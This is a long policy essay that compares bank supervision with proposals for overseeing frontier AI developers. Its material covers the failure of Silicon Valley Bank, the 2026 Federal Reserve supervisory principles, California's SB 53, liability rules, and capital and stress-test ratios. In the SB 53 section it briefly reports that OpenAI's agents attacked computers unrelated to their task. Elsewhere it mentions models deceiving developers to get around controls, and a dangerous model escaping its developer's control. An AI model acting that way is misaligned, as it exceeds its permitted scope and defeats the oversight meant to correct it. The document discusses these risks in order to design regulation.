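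Hiring outside reviewers does not guarantee a useful review. In 2011 federal regulators ordered large mortgage companies to hire consultants to look for borrowers the companies had wrongly foreclosed on. The consultants collected nearly $2 billion before the regulators gave up on most of the reviews in 2013 and arranged payments to borrowers instead. Private reviewers can cost more than the officials they replace when the task is large and vague.

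In banking, private auditors supply skill and labour, while the law secures their access, discourages them from pleasing the client, and sends their findings to someone who can act on them. An AI supervisor that relied on private evaluators under similar rules could have far fewer than 150 staff. It would still need enough specialists of its own to choose the evaluators, ask them the right questions and recognise a weak report.

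## The case that bank supervision is itself a poor model

Some experts on bank supervision doubt that supervisors can reliably recognise a serious problem and act on it. Michelle Bowman and the banks' trade groups think examiners have drifted into checking procedures and paperwork and missed the risk of financial losses. Daniel Tarullo, who led the Federal Reserve's regulatory work after the financial crisis, thinks supervision will fail badly from time to time whoever is in charge. Both cite the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB).

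### Silicon Valley Bank

SVB served technology start-ups and had quadrupled in size in a few years. Uninsured deposits made up 94% of its total, compared with about 45% across the industry, so most of the money belonged to customers who had a reason to withdraw it if the bank looked weak. SVB had put much of that money into long-dated bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. It reported equity of $15 billion at the end of that year, but Tarullo notes that its equity was minus $3 billion at market prices. Its capital ratios looked healthy because the rules let it ignore most of the loss until it sold the bonds. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after that.

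A former senior supervisor told Tarullo that "everything" had gone wrong. The supervisors had worried about SVB's liquidity, but they looked almost entirely at its process for managing liquidity rather than at how much cash it could raise. In July 2022 SVB lacked the 30-day buffer its own stress test called for. The supervisors took no action, perhaps because they accepted the managers' argument that the shortfall was only "operational". When SVB's models gave unwelcome results, the bank changed the models' assumptions instead of its practices, and the supervisors again failed to respond quickly or firmly. The bank also had no chief risk officer for most of its last year.

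### Bowman's criticism

Bowman (2026), in *Modernizing supervision and regulation*, blames SVB's collapse partly on supervisory work that kept expanding and lacked focus. She says this led both the examiners and the bank to overlook or play down severe interest-rate and liquidity risks. She also thinks supervision had spread to subjects with little bearing on whether a bank survives. The Federal Reserve has since stopped considering "reputational risk", which she says officials had misused against politically unpopular activities, and has withdrawn its guidance on climate risk.

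Banks make similar complaints. A representative of the Bank Policy Institute, the trade association of the largest American banks, criticised the supervision of SVB before Congress in May 2023. When the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed to limit examiners' demands, one supporter of the proposal said that a high percentage of findings concerned non-financial risks and that bank employees were spending more and more time complying with examiners' mandates (Federal Register, 2026).

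Banks want fewer demands, so their complaints alone are weak evidence. But Tarullo, who thinks Bowman's reforms are badly misguided, accepts part of the criticism. He says examiners sometimes issue a demand over a minor problem to show their superiors that they are paying attention. He says they may also press a bank to adopt a supposed best practice when its own method works just as well.

SVB's failure supports Bowman's argument less clearly than she suggests. The bank's supervisors certainly paid too much attention to process, but they might have missed the losses on its balance sheet even with more time. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that they were apparently reassured because SVB was buying safe government-backed bonds, and did not realise that rising interest rates would reduce the price at which the bank could sell them. A shorter list of duties would not have given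 the supervisors the better understanding of bonds that they needed.

### What the regulators have changed since 2025

In *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Aiken and Williams (2025) told Federal Reserve staff to concentrate on material financial risks. Bowman said the Federal Reserve was not narrowing its focus "but sharpening it", though the staff memo itself called the change a significant shift, according to Reg Report (2025). In April, Guynn and Williams (2026) replaced the 2025 statement with a more detailed version, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, which reverses several practices in the 2025 manual for the eight largest banks.

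| Subject | Manual of April 2025 | Principles of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Matters requiring attention about a bank's safety | For a weakness the bank must correct within a reasonable time | Only for a weakness that has done significant harm to the bank's finances, or has a significant probability of doing so |
| Lesser problems | No written advice | Written observations that do not bind the bank |
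| Horizontal examinations | Central to the yearly plan | Only if a senior official decides that the benefits outweigh the costs |
| Checking repairs | Examiners verify them, and always test repairs required by enforcement actions themselves | Examiners rely on the bank's internal audit department if it is effective and has checked the repair |

The Federal Reserve issued a further edition on 24 September 2026.

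Under the April principles, supervisors must find an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm" before taking enforcement action over an unsafe practice. Abnormal means either substantially higher than normal or significant. Staff need enough evidence to make their estimate plausible, and the Federal Reserve is developing numerical tests to help them. A loss would clearly count as significant if it left the bank less than well capitalised, whether staff value its assets at historical cost or at market prices.

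SVB would easily have met that test by the end of 2022, so the new standard would have allowed examiners to demand that it deal with its bonds, if they had noticed the problem. They would have found it harder to justify demanding that SVB fill the chief risk officer post, because a vacancy does not cause a loss by itself.

If a bank finds a serious weakness itself and promptly starts to fix it, examiners now normally record an observation instead of making a formal demand. This gives banks a good reason to look for their own faults and admit them. Examiners must also close a demand as soon as the bank has fixed the problem, without waiting to see whether the repair lasts. If the repair fails, they can issue a new demand.

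In February 2026 the Federal Reserve began reviewing its outstanding demands about banks' safety, and it is closing or downgrading those that don't meet a new standard. Its *Supervisory Developments* counts 121 outstanding at the eight largest banks at the end of 2025, or about 15 each. If that number falls in 2026, part of the fall will be due to the new standard rather than to improvement in the banks.

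The same is true of the ratings. The share of large institutions that counted as "well managed" rose in January 2026, when a new definition of the term took effect. Tarullo points out that a bank can now count as well managed even with a "deficient" rating for governance and controls.

The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that the Federal Reserve would also cut its supervision staff by 30%. The Fed had about 3,700 supervision staff in 2022, so a 30% cut from that level would leave about 2,600, slightly more than the 2,448 it had in 2001. The combined assets of the five largest bank holding companies more than tripled between 1999 and 2024, after adjusting for inflation.

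The OCC and the FDIC have gone further by putting their new standard into a binding rule, which they finalised in August 2026 and which took effect on 2 November. It defines an "unsafe or unsound practice", the usual legal ground for ordering a bank to stop doing something. Some courts had relied on a 1966 definition that covered imprudent conduct whose *possible* consequences included abnormal risk or loss. According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), imprudent conduct now qualifies only if it is *likely* to cause material harm to the bank's finances, poses a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund, or has already caused harm. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

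On 6 October 2026 Bowman announced that the Federal Reserve would reorganise supervision into five regions, each with a leader accountable for all its supervisory work. Examiners will stay where they are and keep their current banks, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). At present Washington sets policy and the twelve Reserve Banks carry it out. Bowman thinks this lets each blame the other. She also wants fewer committees. The Standard quotes her as saying they became "a source for plausible deniability" and discouraged examiners from acting promptly.

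### Barr's reply

Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, gave a speech the day the Federal Reserve released the first set of principles. He warned that cutting staff, weakening the ratings and narrowing the definition of unsafe practices would make it harder for examiners to act before dangerous risks built up.

The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of SVB, which Barr led, points to a different lesson from Bowman's. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. The review concluded that supervisors had found many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them fast enough, though Bowman could take the number of findings as proof that supervisors were scattering their attention. The review partly blamed an earlier push for lighter supervision, because staff said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence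 before acting. If that is right, the 2026 principles could make the delay worse, since they require examiners to estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be.

Barr had been in charge of supervision since July 2022, so he had some reason to emphasise in his review what his predecessors had done. But Tarullo also infers from the inspector general's report that senior officials had made it harder for SVB's examiners to start formal enforcement. The slowness that Bowman's independent review found fits either explanation.

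Opponents of the OCC and FDIC rule made the related objection that poor policies and procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied in the Federal Register that these critics had not demonstrated the link and that it did not match the agencies' own experience. Yet SVB seems to be an example of that link. The bank rewrote its model because it disliked the results, a failure of process that helped conceal a very large financial risk. Bowman may be right that examiners waste time on paperwork, but they cannot always tell which paperwork matters until they have read it.

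### Tarullo's criticism

Tarullo doesn't think better leaders would be enough. Congress told the agencies to keep banks safe and sound, but neither Congress nor the agencies have said how safe. Because the risk of failure can't be observed, supervisors can't easily show that they have done enough, and after any failure people can easily say they should have done more. SVB mostly complied with the rules, so it is hard to say exactly what its supervisors were supposed to do beyond enforcing them.

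It is also hard to tell whether supervisors are doing their jobs well, because even an examiner's superiors rely largely on what the examiner tells them. A bank that receives an unreasonable demand can complain to senior officials or to a friendly member of Congress. But if an examiner fails to make a necessary demand, usually nobody complains, and the mistake may not be discovered until a recession years later. The complaints that reach senior officials will therefore mostly be about supervisors who are too strict.

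Politicians often add to this pressure in good times. When the agencies proposed guidance in 2006 to restrain banks' lending on commercial property, members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm economic growth. Over 500 banks failed in the years that followed, many after large losses on such loans.

Agency leaders can also relax supervision without changing any rule, which Tarullo calls "stealth deregulation". He expects this to get worse after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the June 2026 Supreme Court decision that ended Federal Trade Commission members' legal protection against dismissal by the president. He thinks the decision quite likely covers the OCC and the FDIC too, though probably not the Federal Reserve. An agency head the president can dismiss will find it harder to restrain lending in an election year.

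The most original part of Tarullo's argument is about leaders who *want* strict supervision. They notice a danger and tell examiners to look for it, then notice another the next year, and the priorities accumulate into a checklist. An examiner who works through the whole list has done what her superiors asked. If she neglects an item to pursue a hunch, she risks a reprimand, and if the hunch leads nowhere, she may also lose standing with her colleagues and the bank. Supervisors have told Tarullo that a bank's failure usually seems unlikely and distant, while the harm to their careers from ignoring the agency's priorities is immediate.

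Examiners who follow the checklist may therefore search hard for problems their leaders already know about and miss the ones nobody has thought of. They may also write up trivial faults in whatever is on the list. This would explain how supervisors can be too strict and too lax at the same bank, and the paperwork Bowman complains about would be a symptom of the problem Tarullo describes. Her instruction to concentrate on material financial risks also comes from the top, so cautious examiners could treat it as a new checklist.

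Tarullo thinks the Federal Reserve's programme for the eight largest banks is better placed than the rest of the system to avoid this. Its committees bring supervisors together with economists and market specialists, and let staff mention a worry informally before they have built a case for it. Bowman sees committees mainly as a cause of delay. None of the eight banks has failed since the programme began, but they have also had to hold much more capital, so the record is weak evidence for either view. Some participants have told Tarullo that the programme had become rigid even before the recent cuts.

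Tarullo admits that his evidence has a similar weakness. It comes mostly from banks that failed, and decisions that seemed reasonable at the time can look foolish afterwards. He believes supervision is usually fairly effective and banking needs it, but he claims its failures will keep recurring. As evidence, he points out that the Federal Reserve criticised itself after 2008 in much the same terms that reviewers used after SVB.

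He considers several remedies and finds most too small or impractical. For instance, tying examiners' pay to the market price of their bank's shares and debt would not work, because the market can't price the problems examiners are supposed to uncover. He has more hope for an AI model that would read confidential bank data and flag anything unusual. Supervisors would have to investigate each warning and record their decision, and their superiors would have to record whether they agreed. Career concerns would not stop the model from issuing an unpopular warning.

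The written record may be at least as important as the model. A Federal Reserve model had already indicated a possible liquidity problem at SVB, and nobody followed up. An agency that used AI to supervise AI developers might also have to buy its model from one of the companies it was supervising.

### What each criticism means for AI

Bowman's criticism suggests that an AI supervisor should have a short list of harms to prevent, which is also what Wills proposes. But Bowman's method would be hard to copy. Suppose supervisors discovered that a developer had released a model without a sign-off that its own safety framework required. Under the Federal Reserve's new standard, they could demand a fix only if they could plausibly estimate a significant probability of significant harm. Bank examiners can support such an estimate by comparing a bank's losses with its capital. AI supervisors would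 often have nothing comparable, and much of what they could inspect would be the policies, procedures and documents that Bowman wants examiners to treat as secondary.

AI supervisors could instead ask which serious harm a demand would make less likely, and how. Demanding a missing sign-off on a model that can break into computer networks would easily pass this test, while demanding consistent formatting in a quarterly report would not. Supervisors should also avoid praising a developer's procedure for testing models without reading the test results, which would be much the same mistake that SVB's supervisors made.

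Tarullo's criticism is harder to address through the design of an agency. A new AI agency would probably begin with a list of priorities such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and its examiners would have the same reasons as bank examiners to stick to the list. The agency could reserve part of each team's time for subjects outside the list, and publish its priorities so that outsiders could point out what was missing. It could also keep a record of every warning that a senior official rejected. These measures would help, but examiners would still be overseeing popular products, and their careers would still depend on their superiors.

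Supervisory failure might also do more harm in AI than in banking, where capital, deposit insurance and well-practised procedures for closing failed banks help contain the losses. AI has no similar arrangements for a dangerous model that has escaped its developer's control. A government that copied the Federal Reserve's dedicated supervisory teams should therefore expect them to miss something serious eventually, and should decide in advance what else would limit the damage.

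## The case for fixed rules, disclosure and liability instead of official discretion

Bowman and Tarullo criticise how bank supervisors use their judgement. Other critics object to giving officials so much discretion, however well they use it. The alternative is for governments to set duties in advance, require AI developers to publish what they are doing, and let courts deal with any harm. Few people defend all three measures together, but each has advocates.

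In a 2023 essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, and that licensing models would concentrate power in the few companies allowed to build them. He would instead regulate high-risk applications and hold the people responsible for them liable. A hospital that diagnosed patients with AI, for example, would be liable for its diagnoses. This approach works less well for harms that occur before anyone outside the company uses the model, such as a model escaping during internal research.

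Toner and Fist, who worked at two Washington think tanks, are milder critics. In *Regulating the AI Frontier*, written after a series of workshops in 2023, they said it was too early to license developers or prescribe safety tests, because good practice was immature and agencies had too few experts. They would start with a registry where developers report the computing power behind each model, its test results, and how they manage its risks. They also warned that powerful incumbents might capture the regulator, although Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time and staff from OpenAI and Microsoft advised the workshops.

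### Why these critics distrust discretion

A firm should be able to find out what the law requires before it acts, and the law should treat similar firms alike. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defends discretion, but one of its examples shows a drawback. A driver can obey a limit of 70 miles per hour by looking at the speedometer, but has to guess what the police officer will think if the rule is only to "drive at a reasonable speed".

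Unequal treatment would matter more in AI than in most industries because there are so few developers. Suppose supervisors held back one company's model for two months over doubts about its testing, and let a rival release a similar model. The first company might lose its lead. The supervisors might have had good reasons, but if they kept them confidential, as bank supervisors do, outsiders could not rule out favouritism.

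Informal pressure is also hard to challenge. A company can ask a court to overturn an order, but a supervisor's hint leaves the court little to review, even if the company feels it has to comply. An agency can more easily expand its remit through informal supervision, because it can ask about a new subject without first passing a rule. A president who wanted to punish an unfriendly developer could do so more quietly through examiners than through legislation.

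The argument that official discretion favours incumbents is weaker. A large company that has many lawyers and has known its supervisors for years will cope better with vague expectations than a newcomer. But most proposals would supervise only the biggest developers, so newcomers would be exempt until they had grown. A long list of fixed rules would also favour companies with many lawyers.

### The dispute over reputation risk

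American bank supervisors recently gave up their discretion to judge banks on reputation risk, for much the same reasons. In 1995 the OCC began to organise its examinations around nine categories of risk. Most, such as credit risk and liquidity risk, concerned money a bank might lose or run short of. Another was reputation risk, the danger that the public would come to think badly of the bank. An examiner could therefore object to a bank's lawful customer because other people might disapprove.

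In a Federal Reserve Board statement (2026), Bowman cited troubling cases in which supervisors used reputation risk to press banks to drop customers over their politics, religion or unpopular but lawful businesses. Critics call this "debanking". The OCC began deleting reputation risk from its handbooks in March 2025, according to the legal news site Mondaq, and the Federal Reserve announced a similar change that year.

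In April 2026 the OCC and the FDIC made the change a binding rule and published it with their reasons in the Federal Register (2026). Their examiners may no longer criticise a bank over reputation risk, even informally, or encourage it to close an account for that reason. A ban on formal orders alone would have achieved little, because examiners rarely need a formal order to get a bank to act.

The agencies admitted that they had never been able to tell banks how to measure reputation risk, and that their judgements had sometimes reflected the personal views of staff. The OCC also found that its reputation ratings did not help predict which banks would fail once it accounted for the banks' main supervisory ratings. This is suggestive, but bank failures are rare, and a bank might have avoided failure by responding to criticism.

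Some commenters on the rule said the agencies had not shown that supervisors caused debanking, while others said it had happened to them. The agencies replied that the potential for misuse was itself a reason to remove reputation risk from supervision. People who distrust official discretion will find this sensible, because abuse in confidential conversations is hard to document. But applied consistently, the same reasoning would count against nearly everything supervisors do.

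The agencies did not eliminate all discretion. Examiners may still criticise the same customer relationship as a credit or operational risk, provided this is not a pretext, and someone has to judge whether it is.

An AI supervisor responsible for preventing loss of control would face some of the same questions, such as how a developer should measure the risk and whether a bad grade predicts an accident. But to assess reputation risk, examiners had to guess what the public would think of a bank's customer. Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is a question of fact, even if it is difficult to test. The episode therefore supports limiting AI supervisors to a short list of harms, as Wills proposes, more than it supports having no supervisors.

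### What California requires

California already has a disclosure law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Most of the law's duties apply to developers that meet its 10^26-operation test and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year.

The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

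| What a large developer discloses | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Its safety framework, including capability thresholds, safeguards and security | The public | Reviewed every year, with important changes published and justified within 30 days |
| A report on each new model, with summaries of its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played | The public | At or before release |
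| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models | California's Office of Emergency Services, confidentially | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
| A critical safety incident | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovering it |
| An incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |

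A large developer must also follow its own framework and not make materially false statements about it. Employees who work on safety incidents can report serious dangers to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate against them. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

This approach addresses many of the critics' complaints. A developer knows what to file and when, its large rivals have the same duties, and the law gives no official the power to hold back a release. The Attorney General has to prove a violation in court to punish a company.

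SB 53 specifies what companies must disclose much more precisely than how safe they must be. Each company writes its own framework, and the law sets no minimum standard for it. The law also does not empower the Office of Emergency Services to question a developer's staff or demand the test records behind a summary. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify each redaction where they can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

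The definition of a critical safety incident also leaves gaps. If someone stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft unless it resulted in death or injury. OpenAI would have had to report its agents' attack on computers unrelated to their task only if someone was hurt, the damage reached $1 billion, or the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue for months about whether an incident meets this definition, as they could with the one in the EU's reporting duty.

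Earlier drafts of the law were stricter. A July 2025 version required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the final text requires none. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed assessments of internal use from public view, according to a later analysis from the California Legislature. The maximum penalty for a violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year. Companies can evidently hope to soften fixed rules as well as supervisors, but anyone can compare the drafts of a law, which outsiders cannot do with a supervisor's private advice.

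### Leaving harm to the courts

Under ordinary negligence law, victims usually have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when experts disagree about what careful AI development involves. SB 53 does not itself compensate victims, but an injured person might use a developer's published framework as evidence that the developer broke its promises.

The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in a 2024 article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, for holding developers strictly liable for certain harms, meaning that they would pay damages however careful they had been. One advantage over supervision is that a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to act on everything it knows about its model, even if no official has discovered that information.

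But a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected liability is only $1 billion, because it would go bankrupt after paying $100 billion. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. If such an accident had a 10% chance of occurring, the court would have to add $90 billion to the award to make up the missing $9 billion of expected liability. That is nearly everything the developer owns, and it is hard to imagine a court awarding it over a minor accident. Weil would also require insurance, but insurers can't pay unlimited sums either.

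Liability probably works best for accidents that are large enough to hurt a developer but small enough that it can pay for them. Schuett and colleagues list liability as one of several possible means of enforcement and expect governments to need more than one.

### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues concede much of the case against discretion, writing that broad principles give companies less certainty than rules, cost more to enforce, and can lead to bias or arbitrary decisions. They still recommend starting with principles, such as a duty to keep the risks from frontier AI at an acceptable level. Developers would decide how to comply, and regulators would have access to information and the power to correct inadequate practices. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. As good practice emerged, governments would replace many of the principles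 with specific rules.

Schuett and colleagues' main reason for not writing specific rules too early is that nobody yet knows which practices make a frontier model safe. An early rule could require a useless test, and companies might pass it and do nothing more. Companies can also cheat on tests. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to lower their emissions when they detected an official test. Toner and Fist worry that companies could similarly evade thresholds. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so people who want to avoid scrutiny split their cash into smaller transactions.

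Schuett and colleagues also think it is much easier to judge a safety practice than to prescribe one. METR's May review of Anthropic supports this, because METR could see that a survey was poor evidence without having a perfect method of its own. But Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators currently have limited expertise. Until the agencies had hired enough people, outside experts would have to make many of the judgements.

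They list the assumptions behind their advice and say that heavier use of rules might be better if some of those assumptions are wrong. One assumption is that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty because they are rich and have millions of customers. This seems right, but a rich company can still suffer from unfair treatment.

The critics' best answer is that temporary discretion may become permanent. American bank supervisors kept wide discretion even as the rules multiplied. American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome without preventing accidents such as Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues explain that nuclear regulators, unlike AI regulators, initially knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology. That explains why nuclear regulation started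 with detailed rules, but it gives no assurance that AI officials would give up their discretion later. A law could help by making the broad powers expire unless legislators renewed them.

### What would show that fixed rules are enough

Both sides want compulsory reporting now. Schuett and colleagues think governments can already specify what developers must report about their models. Toner and Fist would first require developers to report the safety tests they run, and later make some of those tests mandatory. Both sides also want the government to build its own expertise. They disagree mostly about who should judge whether a developer's safety work is good enough in the years before anyone can write a rule for it. Schuett and colleagues would let officials decide. Under a disclosure law, the developer would decide and the public could object. Under Weil's proposal, a court would decide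 after harm had occurred.

California's law will provide some evidence of whether fixed reporting duties work. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If journalists and whistleblowers rarely uncover a serious incident that the developer had not already reported, the duties are probably working. The summary will be anonymised and aggregated, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a particular incident was reported. The state could compare the incidents uncovered with those reported and publish the result.

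METR's work inside Anthropic offers another test of disclosure, since its evaluators can compare what the company publishes with what its risk teams know. If they found nothing important missing from the published documents after a year or two, supervisors with similar access would probably add little at Anthropic. The finding would be weaker evidence about developers that had not volunteered for the comparison. A few years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence either way, because even badly regulated developers might avoid one for that long.

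## What capital and liquidity ratios do for a bank supervisor

Nobody can yet write a rule specifying how safe a frontier AI model must be. Bank regulators cannot quite do this for banks either, but they can set minimums for two ratios. The capital ratio measures how large a loss a bank could absorb, and the liquidity coverage ratio measures whether it could survive a month of heavy withdrawals.

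### The capital ratio

A bank's equity is what its shareholders would have left if the bank sold its assets at their recorded value and paid its debts. Losses come out of equity first, so depositors and other creditors are safe until it runs out. The capital ratio compares equity with the bank's assets and counts riskier assets for more:

capital ratio = equity ÷ risk-weighted assets

Suppose a bank has $200 billion of assets, $187.5 billion of deposits and other debts, and $12.5 billion of equity.

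| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loans | $100 billion | 100% | $100 billion |
| Mortgages | $50 billion | 50% | $25 billion |
| Treasury bonds | $50 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Total | $200 billion | | $125 billion |

Its capital ratio is 12.5 ÷ 125, or 10%. Large American banks must have at least 4.5% plus a buffer of at least 2.5%, and the most systemically important ones also face a surcharge, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. Without a surcharge, this bank needs at least 7%.

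Now suppose $5 billion of the ordinary loans turn out to be worthless. Equity falls to $7.5 billion and risk-weighted assets to $120 billion, so the ratio is 6.25%. The bank has lost 2.5% of its assets but 40% of its equity. The ratio is still above the 4.5% minimum, but the bank has used up part of its buffer, so the rules limit its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. To get back to 7%, it could raise $0.9 billion from shareholders or replace about $13 billion of loans with Treasury bonds. Replacing loans would leave businesses with less credit, which is one reason regulators don't set the requirement very high.

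Treasury bonds have a weight of zero because the government is very unlikely to default, but their price falls when interest rates rise. If this bank's bonds lost a tenth of their market value, the loss would also be $5 billion, and counting it would reduce the ratio to 6%. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026) notes that only the largest banks have to count changes in market value in their main capital ratio, and only for bonds classified as available for sale. Any other bank could still report 10%, much as Silicon Valley Bank reported healthy ratios before it failed.

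Regulators also use a cruder measure, the leverage ratio, which divides equity by total assets without risk weights. It falls from 6.25% to 3.8% after the loan loss. Tarullo points out that the ratio requires as much capital for a short-term Treasury bill as for an unsecured loan to two entrepreneurs working out of a garage. Most regulators therefore treat it as a backup, useful if supposedly safe assets turn out to be risky.

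### The liquidity coverage ratio

A bank with plenty of equity can still fail if its depositors want their money back faster than it can sell its loans. The liquidity coverage ratio tests for this:

liquidity coverage ratio = easily sold assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days of stress

If the bank's $50 billion of Treasury bonds are its only easily sold assets, and it would lose $40 billion in the stress, the ratio is 125%. If it would lose $60 billion, the ratio is 83%. Banks subject to the full requirement must normally stay at 100% or above, so in the second case the bank would have to add $10 billion of liquid assets or change how it funds itself.

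The outflows are assumptions written into the rule, such as that households will withdraw 3% of their stable, insured deposits and companies will withdraw 40% of many kinds of uninsured deposits. A bank that attracts more corporate money therefore needs more liquid assets even if nobody has withdrawn anything. The supervisor doesn't have to persuade the bank's managers that their customers might panic.

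### When a low ratio obliges supervisors to act

In the 1980s American regulators let many savings and loan associations, which mostly made mortgages, stay open after they had become insolvent. Many then took bigger risks and lost more. Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action, which sorts insured banks into five categories, from well capitalised to critically undercapitalised. Under *Section 1831o* of the U.S. Code, the agencies "shall" act on a bank's problems. Tarullo explains that as a bank falls through the categories, its supervisor must take some measures and may take others.

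The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* defines a bank as undercapitalised if it falls below the minimum on any one capital measure. The bank in the example would be undercapitalised after its $5 billion loss because its leverage ratio would be below the 4% minimum. It would have to stop paying dividends, limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital. The FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2024) defines a bank as critically undercapitalised when its tangible equity is 2% or less of its total assets. Loan losses of about $8.7 billion would bring the example bank to that point. Regulators must then normally close it within 90 days, while it may still have enough equity to protect the deposit insurance fund.

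This leaves the bank less room to bargain. Its managers can argue that the economy will soon recover, but the supervisor may not accept that as a reason to do nothing. They can still dispute what the loans are worth. If the bank reported only $2 billion of its $5 billion loss, its capital ratio would be 8.5% and its leverage ratio 5.3%, and it would not be undercapitalised. Someone therefore has to read the loan files to check whether the reported ratio is accurate.

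A legal trigger can also come too late. After the bank failures of 2023, the Basel Committee, the international body that drafts capital standards, warned that rules could give supervisors false comfort and discourage them from stepping in until a bank crossed a threshold, "which may often be too late" (quoted in Tarullo). More than 99% of American banks counted as well capitalised at the end of 2025, so supervisors can learn very little from that category about which banks to worry about.

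### Stress tests

Supervisors can get an earlier warning by estimating what a bank's capital ratio would be after a severe recession. For its annual stress test, the Federal Reserve designs a hypothetical recession. It then uses its own models and each bank's data on its loans, securities and income to project the bank's losses, revenue and capital over nine quarters.

In the scenario for the 2026 stress test, house prices fell by 30%, commercial property prices fell by 39%, and unemployment rose to 10% (Federal Reserve, 2026). The 32 banks lost $708 billion in total. According to the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026), their combined ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, then recovered to 12.7%. First Citizens had the lowest ratio of any bank, at 6.7%.

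The fall of 1.6 percentage points was the smallest since the test was reformed in 2020, according to American Banker's *Banks ace stress test but no capital changes at stake*. The models projected that the banks would earn $719 billion before losses, enough to cover their losses over the whole period. The Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* (2026) attribute the improvement on 2025 mainly to higher interest income, which more than offset higher loan losses, so the smaller fall is not good evidence that banks were making safer loans.

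Stress tests also let supervisors compare banks. Among the eight systemically important American banks, the lowest projected capital ratios ranged from 9.2% at Wells Fargo to 12.6% at JPMorgan Chase. The projected loss rate on credit cards was 9.5% at American Express and 22.7% at Goldman Sachs. That difference gives an examiner a good reason to ask whether Goldman Sachs lends carelessly, though it may have chosen riskier customers and charged them more.

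The test normally also affects how much capital each bank must hold. If a bank's ratio fell by 3.5 points in the test, its buffer would be at least 3.5% instead of 2.5%. The Federal Reserve did not use the 2026 results to set these buffers because it was revising the test.

The revision shows how much a precise number can depend on judgement. Officials choose the hypothetical recession and build the models, and harsher choices lead to higher requirements. Banks had long complained that the tests were subjective, and they sued over them in 2024 (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon*). Bowman promised to publish equations and variables that the Federal Reserve had kept secret. On 30 September its board voted 6–1 to consult the public every year on the scenarios and models and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes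 stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

Barr objected that the changes would significantly weaken the test, as reported in TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. Publishing the models lets outsiders find mistakes in them and makes it harder for officials to treat a bank unfairly. But a bank that knows how the models work can buy assets whose risk they underestimate, improving its result without becoming safer. Nobody will know how large this effect is until banks have taken the new test several times.

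### Who decides how much capital is enough

A capital requirement also records how much risk a government will accept in exchange for more lending. In 2023 American regulators proposed raising the largest banks' requirements by up to 20%. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports that a March 2026 proposal would instead cut them by about 5%. Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reports that on 1 December Bowman said she expected the Federal Reserve to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The right amount of capital probably did not change that much in three years. The banks had lobbied hard against the first proposal, and officials with different views had taken over.

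So a binding ratio makes much of the bargaining public, though it doesn't end it. One dispute is over credit lines that a bank can cancel at any time, such as the unused part of a credit card limit. Banks currently need no capital for these, and the proposal would count 10% of the unused amount. If the bank in the example had $20 billion of such lines, $2 billion would count. At full risk weight, that would add $2 billion to its risk-weighted assets and lower its ratio from 10% to 9.8%. Banks say the change would make them lend less. Regulators reply that banks may not cancel the lines in a crisis. Outsiders can read both arguments, and the outcome will apply to every large bank.

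### What the ratios leave out

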